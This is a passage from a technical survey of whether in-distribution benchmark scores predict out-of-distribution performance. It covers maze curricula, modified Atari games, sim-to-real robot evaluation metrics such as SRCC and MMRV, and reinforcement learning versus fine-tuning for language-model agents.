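Related research lets an algorithm choose the training levels, as the regret-based adversary does in the cheese and dish experiments. An early example, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), states that an agent trained among randomly placed obstacles will fail in a structured maze. A random generator can produce any maze in principle, but a 10 × 10 grid has 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible arrangements of walls, so a particular maze will practically never appear in training.

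Researchers usually test these methods on a small collection of hand-built mazes. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes several, including the spiral Labyrinth and SixteenRooms, where the agent may have to pass through up to 16 rooms. It also defines generated mazes of up to 101 × 101 cells. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), agents trained on 15 × 15 grids. Those trained with ACCEL, a method that repeatedly edits levels useful for training, solved over 50% of 51 × 51 mazes. Agents rarely solved 101 × 101 mazes, so ACCEL's absolute lead there was small. Two versions of ACCEL solved 8% and 7%, compared with 4% each for random training levels and a method that replays selected levels.

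Rankings on individual mazes are unstable. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), ACCEL solved Labyrinth in 73% of attempts and PAIRED+Evo in 51%, but on SixteenRooms PAIRED+Evo led by 78% to 64%. The standard errors over five training seeds were between 13 and 28 points, so neither lead is reliable. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) reports that ACCEL agents varied so much that it tested four training seeds on three of the mazes before selecting one agent, which always reached the goal.

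More recent curriculum studies have similar problems. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), the better of two methods changes from one Lunar Lander test to another. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), all four methods failed completely on several hand-designed problems, and one method's 20% solve rate on another had a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 80%. These OOD tests don't establish a ranking of the methods, so no ID score could predict one.

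Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, criticize hand-built test sets as arbitrary and propose a different test. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels, run each agent ten times on every level, and find the small percentage of levels where it does worst. They then rerun the agent on those levels and report the new success rate. The second run is necessary because some levels look hard only by chance. If the test reused the original ten attempts, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every level would appear to succeed only about 58% of the time on its worst 1% of levels.

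Sampling for Learnability (SFL) is a training method that favors levels the agent solves only sometimes. It scores each level as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate, so the score is highest at 50%. In JaxNav, a simulated robot navigation task, SFL and the other methods had similar average success on random levels. SFL was clearly better on each agent's worst levels and also did well on the out-of-distribution test, a challenging set of hand-designed levels. The average in-distribution score therefore didn't show a difference that appeared in both the worst in-distribution results and the out-of-distribution test.

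In Minigrid, the maze environment that most of these studies use, SFL again did much better on the worst levels, but most methods performed similarly on the hand-built mazes. A developer can learn more from the worst ID results than from the average alone, but the experiments in these two environments don't show that those results reliably predict the OOD ranking.

### Atari games made easier

An agent may fail under a shift only because the new task is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed this by making Atari games easier or changing details that shouldn't matter. They tested about a dozen kinds of agent on 17 games and 32 variations. They also gave people 10 to 15 minutes of practice on an original game before testing them on it and on a variation. People improved on 13 of the 15 games they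 played, while the agents' scores usually fell sharply.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. One variation keeps the opponent still while the ball travels toward the agent. This makes the game easier for a player who watches the ball but removes a cue that many agents rely on. As with the moved coin in CoinRun, an agent's play in the original game can't show whether it learned to follow the ball or the paddle.

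The study gives scores for six deep learning agents, though one of them, C51, lacks results for some games. Three of the variations show how much the effect on the ranking can differ:

| Agent | StarGunner | StarGunner without mountains | Pong | Pong with a still opponent | Fishing Derby | Fishing Derby with fish on different sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59,269 | 50,838 | 19 | −15 | 32 | −90 |
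| C51 | 31,894 | 24,688 | 5 | −13 | 5 | −84 |
| PPO | 29,288 | 15,781 | 18 | −15 | 41 | −98 |
| IMPALA | 166,881 | 171,169 | 9 | 6 | 34 | 27 |
| i-DQN | 55,411 | 9,726 | 19 | −18 | 32 | 20 |
| MDQN | 63,181 | 58,931 | 20 | −16 | 42 | −94 |

The rank correlation between agents' scores on the original and modified games is 0.83 for StarGunner, −0.81 for Pong and −0.49 for Fishing Derby. In StarGunner, the three best agents keep their ranks. In Fishing Derby, the two agents with the highest scores on the original game have the lowest scores on the modified one. IMPALA ranks fifth on the original Pong but is the only agent with a positive score against the still opponent in the modified version.

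The negative correlations are imprecise because four agents score between 18 and 20 on the original Pong and also score similarly on the modified game, so their exact order means little. But IMPALA's result is far outside the reported uncertainty, and a developer who picked the best agent on the original Pong would not have chosen it. On some other variations, the agents cannot be ranked. When Blüml and colleagues added two police cars to Bank Heist, a change that also made robberies more valuable, all five deep agents with reported results scored zero.

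### No agent study on the scale of the image work

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of agents that covers as many methods and shifts as the image studies do. Of the recent studies found that report both scores, the largest is by Blüml and colleagues. It tests at most six deep agents per game, plus several that receive information about objects instead of raw images.

Other recent comparisons are much smaller. *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a few configurations with two or three training seeds each. In a version of Hopper with wind, a change meant to stabilize training raised the median return from 635 to 1,008 under training conditions, from 85 to 255 in a wind of strength 5, and from 197 to 224 at strength 20. The gain thus fell from 373 points to 170 and then 27. The paper tests too few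 configurations to show whether ID gains generally shrink out of distribution.

Träuble and colleagues trained more policies than Miller and colleagues trained image models, but all the policies used the same learning algorithm on one robot, and many shared an encoder. Träuble and colleagues report correlations between ID and OOD reward but did not fit a line to predict one from the other.

Packer and colleagues' experiment was closer in design to the image studies than their tables suggest. To find good training settings, they tried 183 configurations on three versions of each of six tasks, repeating each run five times. They tested all 16,470 resulting agents on all three versions of their task. For each method and training version, the tables report only the setting with the highest ID success rate. The full set of results could show whether the agents in each task fall near a line.

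## From simulator to physical robot

Testing on a physical robot is slow, so developers usually compare policies in a simulator and assume the better one will also be better on the robot. For a policy trained in simulation, the physical robot is an OOD test because real cameras, motors and collisions differ from simulated ones, even if the room and the task stay the same. Träuble and colleagues' robot-finger experiments include such policies.

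### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested such forecasts with nine navigation agents. Each agent had to drive to a point whose distance and direction it knew, using a camera to avoid obstacles. The researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings, and varied the sensors and simulator settings between agents. They then arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three layouts and loaded a scan of each into Habitat. Every agent drove the same routes in the simulated room and on a wheeled robot in the real one. The tests took 40.5 hours on the robot and less than a minute in the simulator.

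Their measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), is the ordinary Pearson correlation across agents:

SRCC = Σ(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*) / √(Σ(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)² · Σ(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*)²)

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s score in simulation, *r*<sub>i</sub> is its score on the robot, and *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages. Kadian and colleagues computed it for the success rate and for SPL, a score that gives less credit for a success if the agent took a detour.

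With the settings of a 2019 public competition, the SRCC was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for the success rate. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. One cause was that simulated agents slid along walls they drove into, whereas the real robot stops on contact. The agents had learned to use the sliding to cut corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, so a recorded path could pass through a wall and be shorter than the shortest possible route.

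Kadian and colleagues then tried every combination of sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. The SRCC was highest with sliding off and no random error, at 0.844 for the success rate and 0.875 for SPL. With those settings, ranking the agents by SPL put five of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, down from nine.

The agents and their physical scores were the same before and after this change. The researchers chose the simulator settings that agreed best with those scores. To show that the new settings predict physical performance, they would need to test agents that weren't used to choose them. With only nine agents, a measured correlation of 0.84 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The change does have a separate justification, because real robots don't slide.

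The improvement may also be specific to the replica of the lab. Kadian and colleagues list the agents' SPL in other scanned buildings from the same collection as the training buildings, which is the closest measure here to an ordinary ID score. The correlation between this score and SPL on the robot, calculated from their figures, is 0.74 with sliding on and only 0.24 with sliding off. The three agents that had trained with sliding did badly in these buildings when it was off, but two of them were among the best four on the robot in the lab. Under either setting, the agent with the highest SPL in the replica was also the best on the robot, so a developer who only wanted the best agent could have used the flawed simulator.

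### Ranking errors weighted by their size

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two physical robot setups. The tested policies were trained by imitation, a form of supervised learning in which the inputs are camera images from recorded demonstrations and the labels are the actions taken in them. Because the demonstrations came from physical robots, the simulator scores are OOD, and the physical scores they are used to predict are closer to the training distribution.

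Pearson correlation has drawbacks as a measure of such a simulator. It is below 1 if the simulator ranks every policy correctly but its scores don't follow a straight line, and it can change a lot with small chance differences between similar policies. Spearman's rank correlation treats a mix-up between two nearly equal policies like one between a good policy and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, their rank violation is the difference between their physical success rates, |*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>|. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all *N* policies:

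MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> violation(*i*, *j*)

Suppose two simulators, X and Y, each test the same three invented policies:

| Policy | Success on robot | Success in simulator X | Success in simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Rank correlation with robot | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation with robot | | 0.91 | −0.09 |
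| MMRV | | 0.067 | 0.267 |

Simulator X swaps A and B, which are 10 points apart on the robot. The largest violations are 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.2/3, or 0.067. Simulator Y swaps B and C, which are 40 points apart, so its MMRV is 0.8/3, or 0.267. Both simulators have the same rank correlation, but a developer who relied on Y could end up with a far worse policy.

Across six policies and three tasks, success in SIMPLER's simulation had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 with success on physical robots, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.056. But three of the six policies were checkpoints of RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. These are easier to tell apart than two finished policies.

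The experiment also included a true ID score, the mean squared error of a policy's predicted actions on held-out demonstrations. This score had a Pearson correlation of only 0.308 with physical success and an MMRV of 0.375, probably because it measures errors in single actions and not how mistakes build up over an episode.

As in the navigation study, much of the work went into making the test predictive. Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated joints until replayed actions moved the simulated arm as they had moved the real one, pasted photographs of the real background into the simulated images, and matched the colors of objects and robot. Matching only some of the visuals could make the test less predictive. On drawer tasks, MMRV rose from 0.087 with no visual matching to 0.142 with only the background and drawer matched, then fell to 0.050 with the robot matched as well.

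In SIMPLER's simulations, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the look of the robot's arm, and another, RT-1-X, was less so. Li and colleagues then tested this prediction by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and found the same difference.

### Newer simulators and an independent comparison

Results from several 2026 simulators match physical results even more closely. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated scores for picking up objects had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 physical tasks. The evidence for opening and closing things was weaker. *DREAM* (2026) reports Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and an MMRV of zero for three policies. Its simulator ranked the policies correctly but underestimated their success rates.

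Other systems replace the physics simulator with a neural network that generates the camera images a robot would see. *RoboWorld* (2026) produced a ranking of eight policies that closely matched a physical leaderboard, and the correlation improved as the test environments and tasks became more varied. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies. However, its network receives the policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so, unlike in *RoboWorld*, the policy never has to respond to the generated images.

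Most of these figures come from the simulators' own developers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, using five recent policies on nine tasks. A VLA (vision-language-action model) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The researchers changed the visual conditions, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object to be handled, both in simulation and on a physical robot. The table shows averages over these changes, but SIMPLER's average excludes new objects because it had no test with them.

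| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies in it | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER did much worse here than in its original study. The tasks and the robot were different, and the new comparison had no barely trained policies to widen the range of scores. The physical ranking is uncertain because each policy had only about 45 trials per type of change, which gives a standard error of up to 7 points. All three simulators were better at finding the best policy than the rank correlations suggest. VLA-Arena and REALM ranked the best policy first for three of the four changes, and SIMPLER did so for two of its three.

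A small amount of fine-tuning in REALM brought the simulated ranking closer to the physical one, probably because the policies no longer failed just because the simulator was unfamiliar. Too much fine-tuning can hide how well a policy generalizes. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small policies, one per task, on 120 demonstrations recorded in SIMPLER's own environment. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with a reported 92 for X-VLA, a much larger model with broad pretraining. A SIMPLER score can predict physical performance only if the policies compared have had similar exposure to the simulator.

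Combining tasks can also produce high correlations. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its correlations over 16 pairs of a method and a task, because four methods per task are too few for stable rankings. *WorldComposer* (2026) also combines four policies with several levels of difficulty, and reports a correlation of 0.91. Suppose methods A and B score 90% and 80% on an easy task in simulation, but 80% and 90% on the robot. On a hard task, they score 20% and 10% in simulation, but 10% and 20% on the robot. The Pearson correlation over the four pairs is 0.96, although on both tasks the better method in simulation is the worse one on the robot. H2RBench therefore also computes MMRV for each task separately.

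### Near-perfect policies in a changed scene

Other tests change the scene within simulation. Most start from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm follows instructions such as putting a bottle in a basket. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny differences in where objects start (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*), so a LIBERO score measures ID performance.

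*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven types of change. Five of the policies had scored between 95.2% and 97.6% on the original tasks. The averages and rank correlations below are calculated from the study's results.

| What changed | Average drop, all ten policies (points) | Success of the five best original policies | Rank correlation with original score, all ten |
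|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 4% to 60% | 0.59 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 31% to 50% | 0.49 |
| Image noise | 40 | 25% to 77% | 0.56 |
| Object layout | 30 | 34% to 77% | 0.82 |
| Lighting | 30 | 59% to 92% | 0.87 |
| Wording of instruction | 25 | 72% to 84% | 0.95 |
| Background | 23 | 80% to 93% | 0.85 |

The original score predicts how the ten policies rank on the overall LIBERO-Plus score fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Much of this correlation comes from weak policies that do poorly on both. Among the five best policies, changing the starting pose exactly reverses the order. UniVLA, which has the lowest original score of the five, does best with a changed starting pose but succeeds in only 4% of episodes with a changed camera viewpoint, so no single ranking of the five holds for both changes.

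The small drop for reworded instructions is misleading, because a policy that ignores the instruction isn't affected by its wording. When Fei and colleagues gave the policy OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the policies they tested tended to carry out the original task.

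Zhou and colleagues found similar behavior in three policies. After they removed the target object, a policy still reached for the object's usual position, much as the CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level without the coin. When they changed objects' positions in one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub> failed every time, while π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 38% of trials. The original scores, mostly above 90%, gave little indication of this difference.

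Training on changed scenes helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Success with changed viewpoints rose from 56% to 93%, but success with changed starting poses rose only from 22% to 30%. After this training, the changed scenes are no longer clearly OOD, so the new scores are not comparable with those of policies trained without such scenes.

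Overall scores have risen since 2025, but policies still have very different weaknesses. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy that scores 96.8% on LIBERO, and the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 98.2%. With changed starting poses, the first policy has a success rate of 61% and the second 96%. With changed viewpoints, the first does better, at 66% compared with 61%. The policy introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus overall, but succeeded in only 9.8% of episodes with a changed viewpoint.

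All these changes are simulated, and the changes that matter most in a simulator may not be the ones that matter most on a physical robot. In the comparison of SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on the physical robot, followed by new layouts. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most by far. Only REALM's ranking of all four types of change matched the ranking from the physical tests.

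### Why a saturated benchmark cannot rank policies

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all the policies of interest score close to the maximum. Chance then accounts for much of the difference between them. If two policies each succeed in 97.5% of 2,000 episodes, the usual number for LIBERO, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.5 points, so a lead of less than one point could easily be luck. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the average LIBERO scores of six current models are all within 1.58 points of each other.

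Researchers nevertheless keep reporting small gains. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They checked claims of a new record and found that only 19.8% could be shown to be statistically significant from the published averages. Some of the others may be real improvements, but showing this would require results for individual episodes.

More episodes would reduce the role of chance, but once every policy can do the original tasks, the score still wouldn't reflect the abilities that matter in a changed scene. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that can't read instructions and looks up each task by number. It came within one point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four task groups. A policy that understands instructions can therefore score about the same as one that has memorized a list of tasks.

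The LIBERO score is still an accurate estimate of performance on LIBERO. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the same generator and ran 10,000 episodes per policy, success rates changed by less than one point. The score supports what Freiesleben and Zezulka call a generalization inference, but not an extrapolation inference to a moved camera.

Some test sets cover only a small part of the training distribution. CALVIN, another manipulation benchmark, varies the blocks' starting positions in training but always uses the same ones in the test. When the test positions were redrawn from the training range, X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 out of five tasks in a row, down from 4.17, while the averages of two older policies fell by less.

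Making a benchmark much harder can create the opposite problem, where every policy fails. In *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a simulation of factory tasks, five policies fine-tuned on LIBERO each failed all 360 episodes. This shows that none is ready for such work, but it doesn't show which is closest to ready.

MMRV only partly penalizes saturation. The formula counts a tie in the simulator as an error for the worse policy of a pair but not for the better one. If all three policies in the earlier example scored 100% in simulation, the MMRV would be (0 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.2, which is lower than simulator Y's 0.267 even though the simulator wouldn't distinguish between the policies. Anyone who reports MMRV should therefore also report the range of simulated scores.

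### Imitation and reinforcement learning under the same shift

The navigation agents learned by reinforcement learning, while the policies in the SIMPLER and LIBERO studies learned mostly by imitation. RIPT-VLA, one of the ten policies in LIBERO-Plus, is an exception because it was trained further with reinforcement learning. RIPT-VLA originally scored 97.5% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%, and their success rates are within three points of each other under every type of change. This is only one pair of policies, and the study was not designed to compare training methods.

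In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) directly compared imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. They trained two versions of the same model, OpenVLA, to put objects on a plate. One imitated 16,000 demonstrations produced by a motion planner, beyond which more demonstrations no longer helped. The other learned from 140 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning with PPO. The table shows average success rates over three random seeds for some of their tests. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives reinforcement learning's lead after a probit transform.

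| Test | Imitation (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Lead (points) | Lead (probit units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions (ID) | 78.1 | 93.8 | 15.7 | 0.76 |
| Unseen table | 71.9 | 84.4 | 12.5 | 0.43 |
| Unseen objects | 45.3 | 71.4 | 26.1 | 0.68 |
| Reworded instructions | 67.2 | 89.1 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 23.9 | 0.70 |
| New starting pose of robot | 33.9 | 79.7 | 45.8 | 1.25 |
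| Object moved during episode | 28.6 | 74.5 | 45.9 | 1.22 |

Reinforcement learning did better in every test, including the ID one, so someone choosing by ID score would have picked the better method. But the ID lead was a poor predictor of the OOD lead, which ranged from 7 points with strong visual interference to 46 when the object moved.

Part of the OOD advantage may reflect the higher ID score. If both policies had lost the same amount on the probit scale, the lead would have stayed at 0.76 units. The lead is clearly larger than that only for the new starting pose and the moved object, where the policy has to act from positions that the planner's demonstrations hardly cover. Liu and colleagues observed that the policy trained by reinforcement learning had learned to recover from failed grasps, while the imitating policy carried on despite its errors. The reinforcement learning policy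 had also encountered a wider range of positions during training.

*π_RL* (2025) applies the same three groups of tests, for vision, language and movement, to other models. In relative terms, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of π<sub>0.5</sub> by 126.7% in the training environment but by only 73.9% under visual changes. Using the ID gain to predict the OOD gain would again have given the right direction but too large a size. Both comparisons took place in simulation, and Liu and colleagues name tests on physical robots as the next step.

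## Language models trained by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers of language models use the same two kinds of training as the robot researchers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and converts the reward *r*<sub>i</sub> of each answer into an advantage:

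*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer to a question is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

### One training environment, four unfamiliar ones

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning helps agents in environments they have not trained in. They used five text-based environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each agent in all five.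 The table shows gains over the original model, in points.

| Training environment | 3B model, gain there | 3B model, average gain elsewhere | 7B model, gain there | 7B model, average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 78.62 | 4.91 | 65.44 | 3.13 |
| WebShop | 72.56 | 6.29 | 57.91 | 4.75 |
| TextCraft | 59.38 | −0.66 | 47.25 | 6.65 |
| BabyAI | 24.72 | 1.40 | 21.79 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | 18.13 | 4.69 | 14.93 | 5.91 |

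The ID gains average 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model, while the OOD gains average just over 3 points for both. The ID gain is also a poor predictor of which training environment produces the largest OOD gain. The rank correlation between the two gains is 0.5 for the 3B model and −0.2 for the 7B model. But with only five environments, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time, so both correlations are weak evidence.

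The comparison is also less direct than the one for image classifiers, because these agents share neither an ID test nor an OOD test. The ALFWorld agent's OOD average excludes ALFWorld, one of the environments where training elsewhere helped least, while the other four agents' averages include it. ID gains depend on the starting score. The 7B model started at 67 in BabyAI, so it could gain at most 33 points there.

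The same training can have opposite effects on different models. After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step. But the 3B model's score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training, which their explanation doesn't cover. The order of training matters too. The 7B model scored 15.63 points higher in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA than after the reverse order.

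Transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues sorted tasks into easy and hard by how often the original 7B model solved them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks improved performance on hard tasks by 64% to 94% as much as training on hard tasks did. Moving from easy to hard tasks is also a distribution shift, but the rules, possible actions and observation format stay the same.

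### Which training environments preserve other skills

A similar experiment with a different model found mostly losses. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The original model almost never succeeded in two of these, so they first prepared two starting models, one with a short round of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other with SFT on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The table shows changes in success rates for the second starting model, in percentage points, calculated from the study's figures.

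| Training environment | ID gain | Average change elsewhere | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All twelve OOD success rates fell. Liu, Guan and colleagues argue that the decline is smaller when the training environment gives the agent more information to read at each step and requires more planning. They measure information by observation length and planning by episode length, counting a failed episode as 50 steps. Training on the abstract puzzle Sokoban preserved other skills better than training on the simulated household, so realism didn't seem to matter.

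With four environments, many explanations fit the results. One is that agents that improve more in training lose more in other environments, which is consistent with the rank correlation of −0.8 between the ID gain and the change elsewhere. To test this, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its ID gain rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's, and its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7. But in the two environments that were OOD for both agents, the Sokoban agent was clearly ahead only in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), and the two were about level in SciWorld (9.7% against 10.0%). More training does seem to reduce OOD performance somewhat, and the choice of environment may matter as well.

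Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu, Guan and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the observations, adding irrelevant text, such as the color of a wall, in half of the training episodes. This raised average OOD success by 1 to 5 points in all six combinations of starting model and environment they tried, while ID gains changed by at most 4 points in either direction. In WebShop, with the second starting model, the agent trained with irrelevant text had an ID gain one point smaller but did 4.4 points better OOD, so a developer choosing by ID score would have rejected it.

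ID scores were sometimes much more misleading about whether written reasoning helps. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained seven pairs of agents that differed only in whether they reasoned step by step before acting. In five pairs, the agent with the higher ID success rate also had the higher average success rate in other environments. In one of the other two, trained in ALFWorld, the agent without reasoning solved more ALFWorld tasks than the agent with reasoning (77.0% against 73.0%) but far fewer WebShop tasks (0.8% against 15.2%). In the other, trained in Sokoban, the agent without reasoning scored 25 points higher on the ID test but did worse in all three other environments.

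Agents with similar ID scores can also differ in OOD performance because of their earlier training. After the same reinforcement learning in Sokoban, agents from the two starting models solved 48.5% and 49.8% of Sokoban puzzles, but 15.0% and 34.0% of WebShop tasks. The starting models had been only four points apart in WebShop. SFT helped agents retain skills from the environments it covered, which didn't include Sokoban. When the agents went on to train in other environments, Sokoban skills declined more in the agent with SFT than in the one without it.

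### Does SFT memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

Much of the debate about training methods for language models started with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the OOD test. The prompt always stated the current rule. After a first round of SFT, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation.

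| Task under the new rule | Before further training (%) | After more SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps that were correct, so success on whole routes is lower. Reinforcement learning improved performance under every new rule, while SFT reduced it. However, the study matched the two methods on computation, not on ID scores. In the image version of the card game, SFT didn't reach the ID performance of reinforcement learning even after ten more attempts with other settings, so the method with the higher ID score was also the better one under the new rules.

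The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on the number of checks per problem and the amount of SFT beforehand. A checking program reported errors in the model's answer, and the model could then try again. In the text card game, the OOD gain was 5.99 points with ten checks per problem but 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning failed to restore OOD performance when it started from a model with too much SFT. It made no progress without any SFT because the original model didn't follow the required format.

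Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace most of SFT's failures to training prompts that never change. If every prompt defines the actions in the same way, a model can ignore the definitions without doing worse in training. They tested this in Sokoban with a fake environment. The prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but the environment accepted only the original words, such as "up". A Qwen2.5-7B model trained by SFT succeeded 93% of the time there, but never when the environment required numbers. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instructions.

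To address this, they gave the actions random names in every training example. They also tried example answers that included step-by-step reasoning, and compared all of these with reinforcement learning that started from a little SFT. The table gives Qwen's success rates in Sokoban. The last two columns are averages over three sets of new action names and three kinds of harder puzzle.

| Training | Training conditions (ID, %) | New action names (%) | Harder puzzles (%) |
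|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 88 | 32 |
| SFT with reasoning | 100 | 58 | 46 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 67 | 27 |

The two SFT models that reason have the same ID score but differ by 40 points when the actions have new names. How well the ID score predicts OOD performance depends on the shift. For harder puzzles, it ranks the five methods correctly apart from that tie, as it does for the study's second base model, Llama-3.1-8B. For new action names, it is nearly useless for both base models. In the card game, the ID ranking also matched the ranking when jacks, queens and kings had new values. However, Lin and colleagues selected each method's checkpoint by its average over both ID and OOD tests, which a developer without OOD data couldn't do.

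These results show that SFT can do more than memorize, but they are weaker evidence that it generalizes as well as reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the reinforcement learning models had lower ID scores than the best SFT models, and Llama's reached only 43%, so they may have learned the task less well. The example answers with reasoning also came from another model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, so the SFT models were partly learning what reinforcement learning had found.

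### Matching the amount of training data

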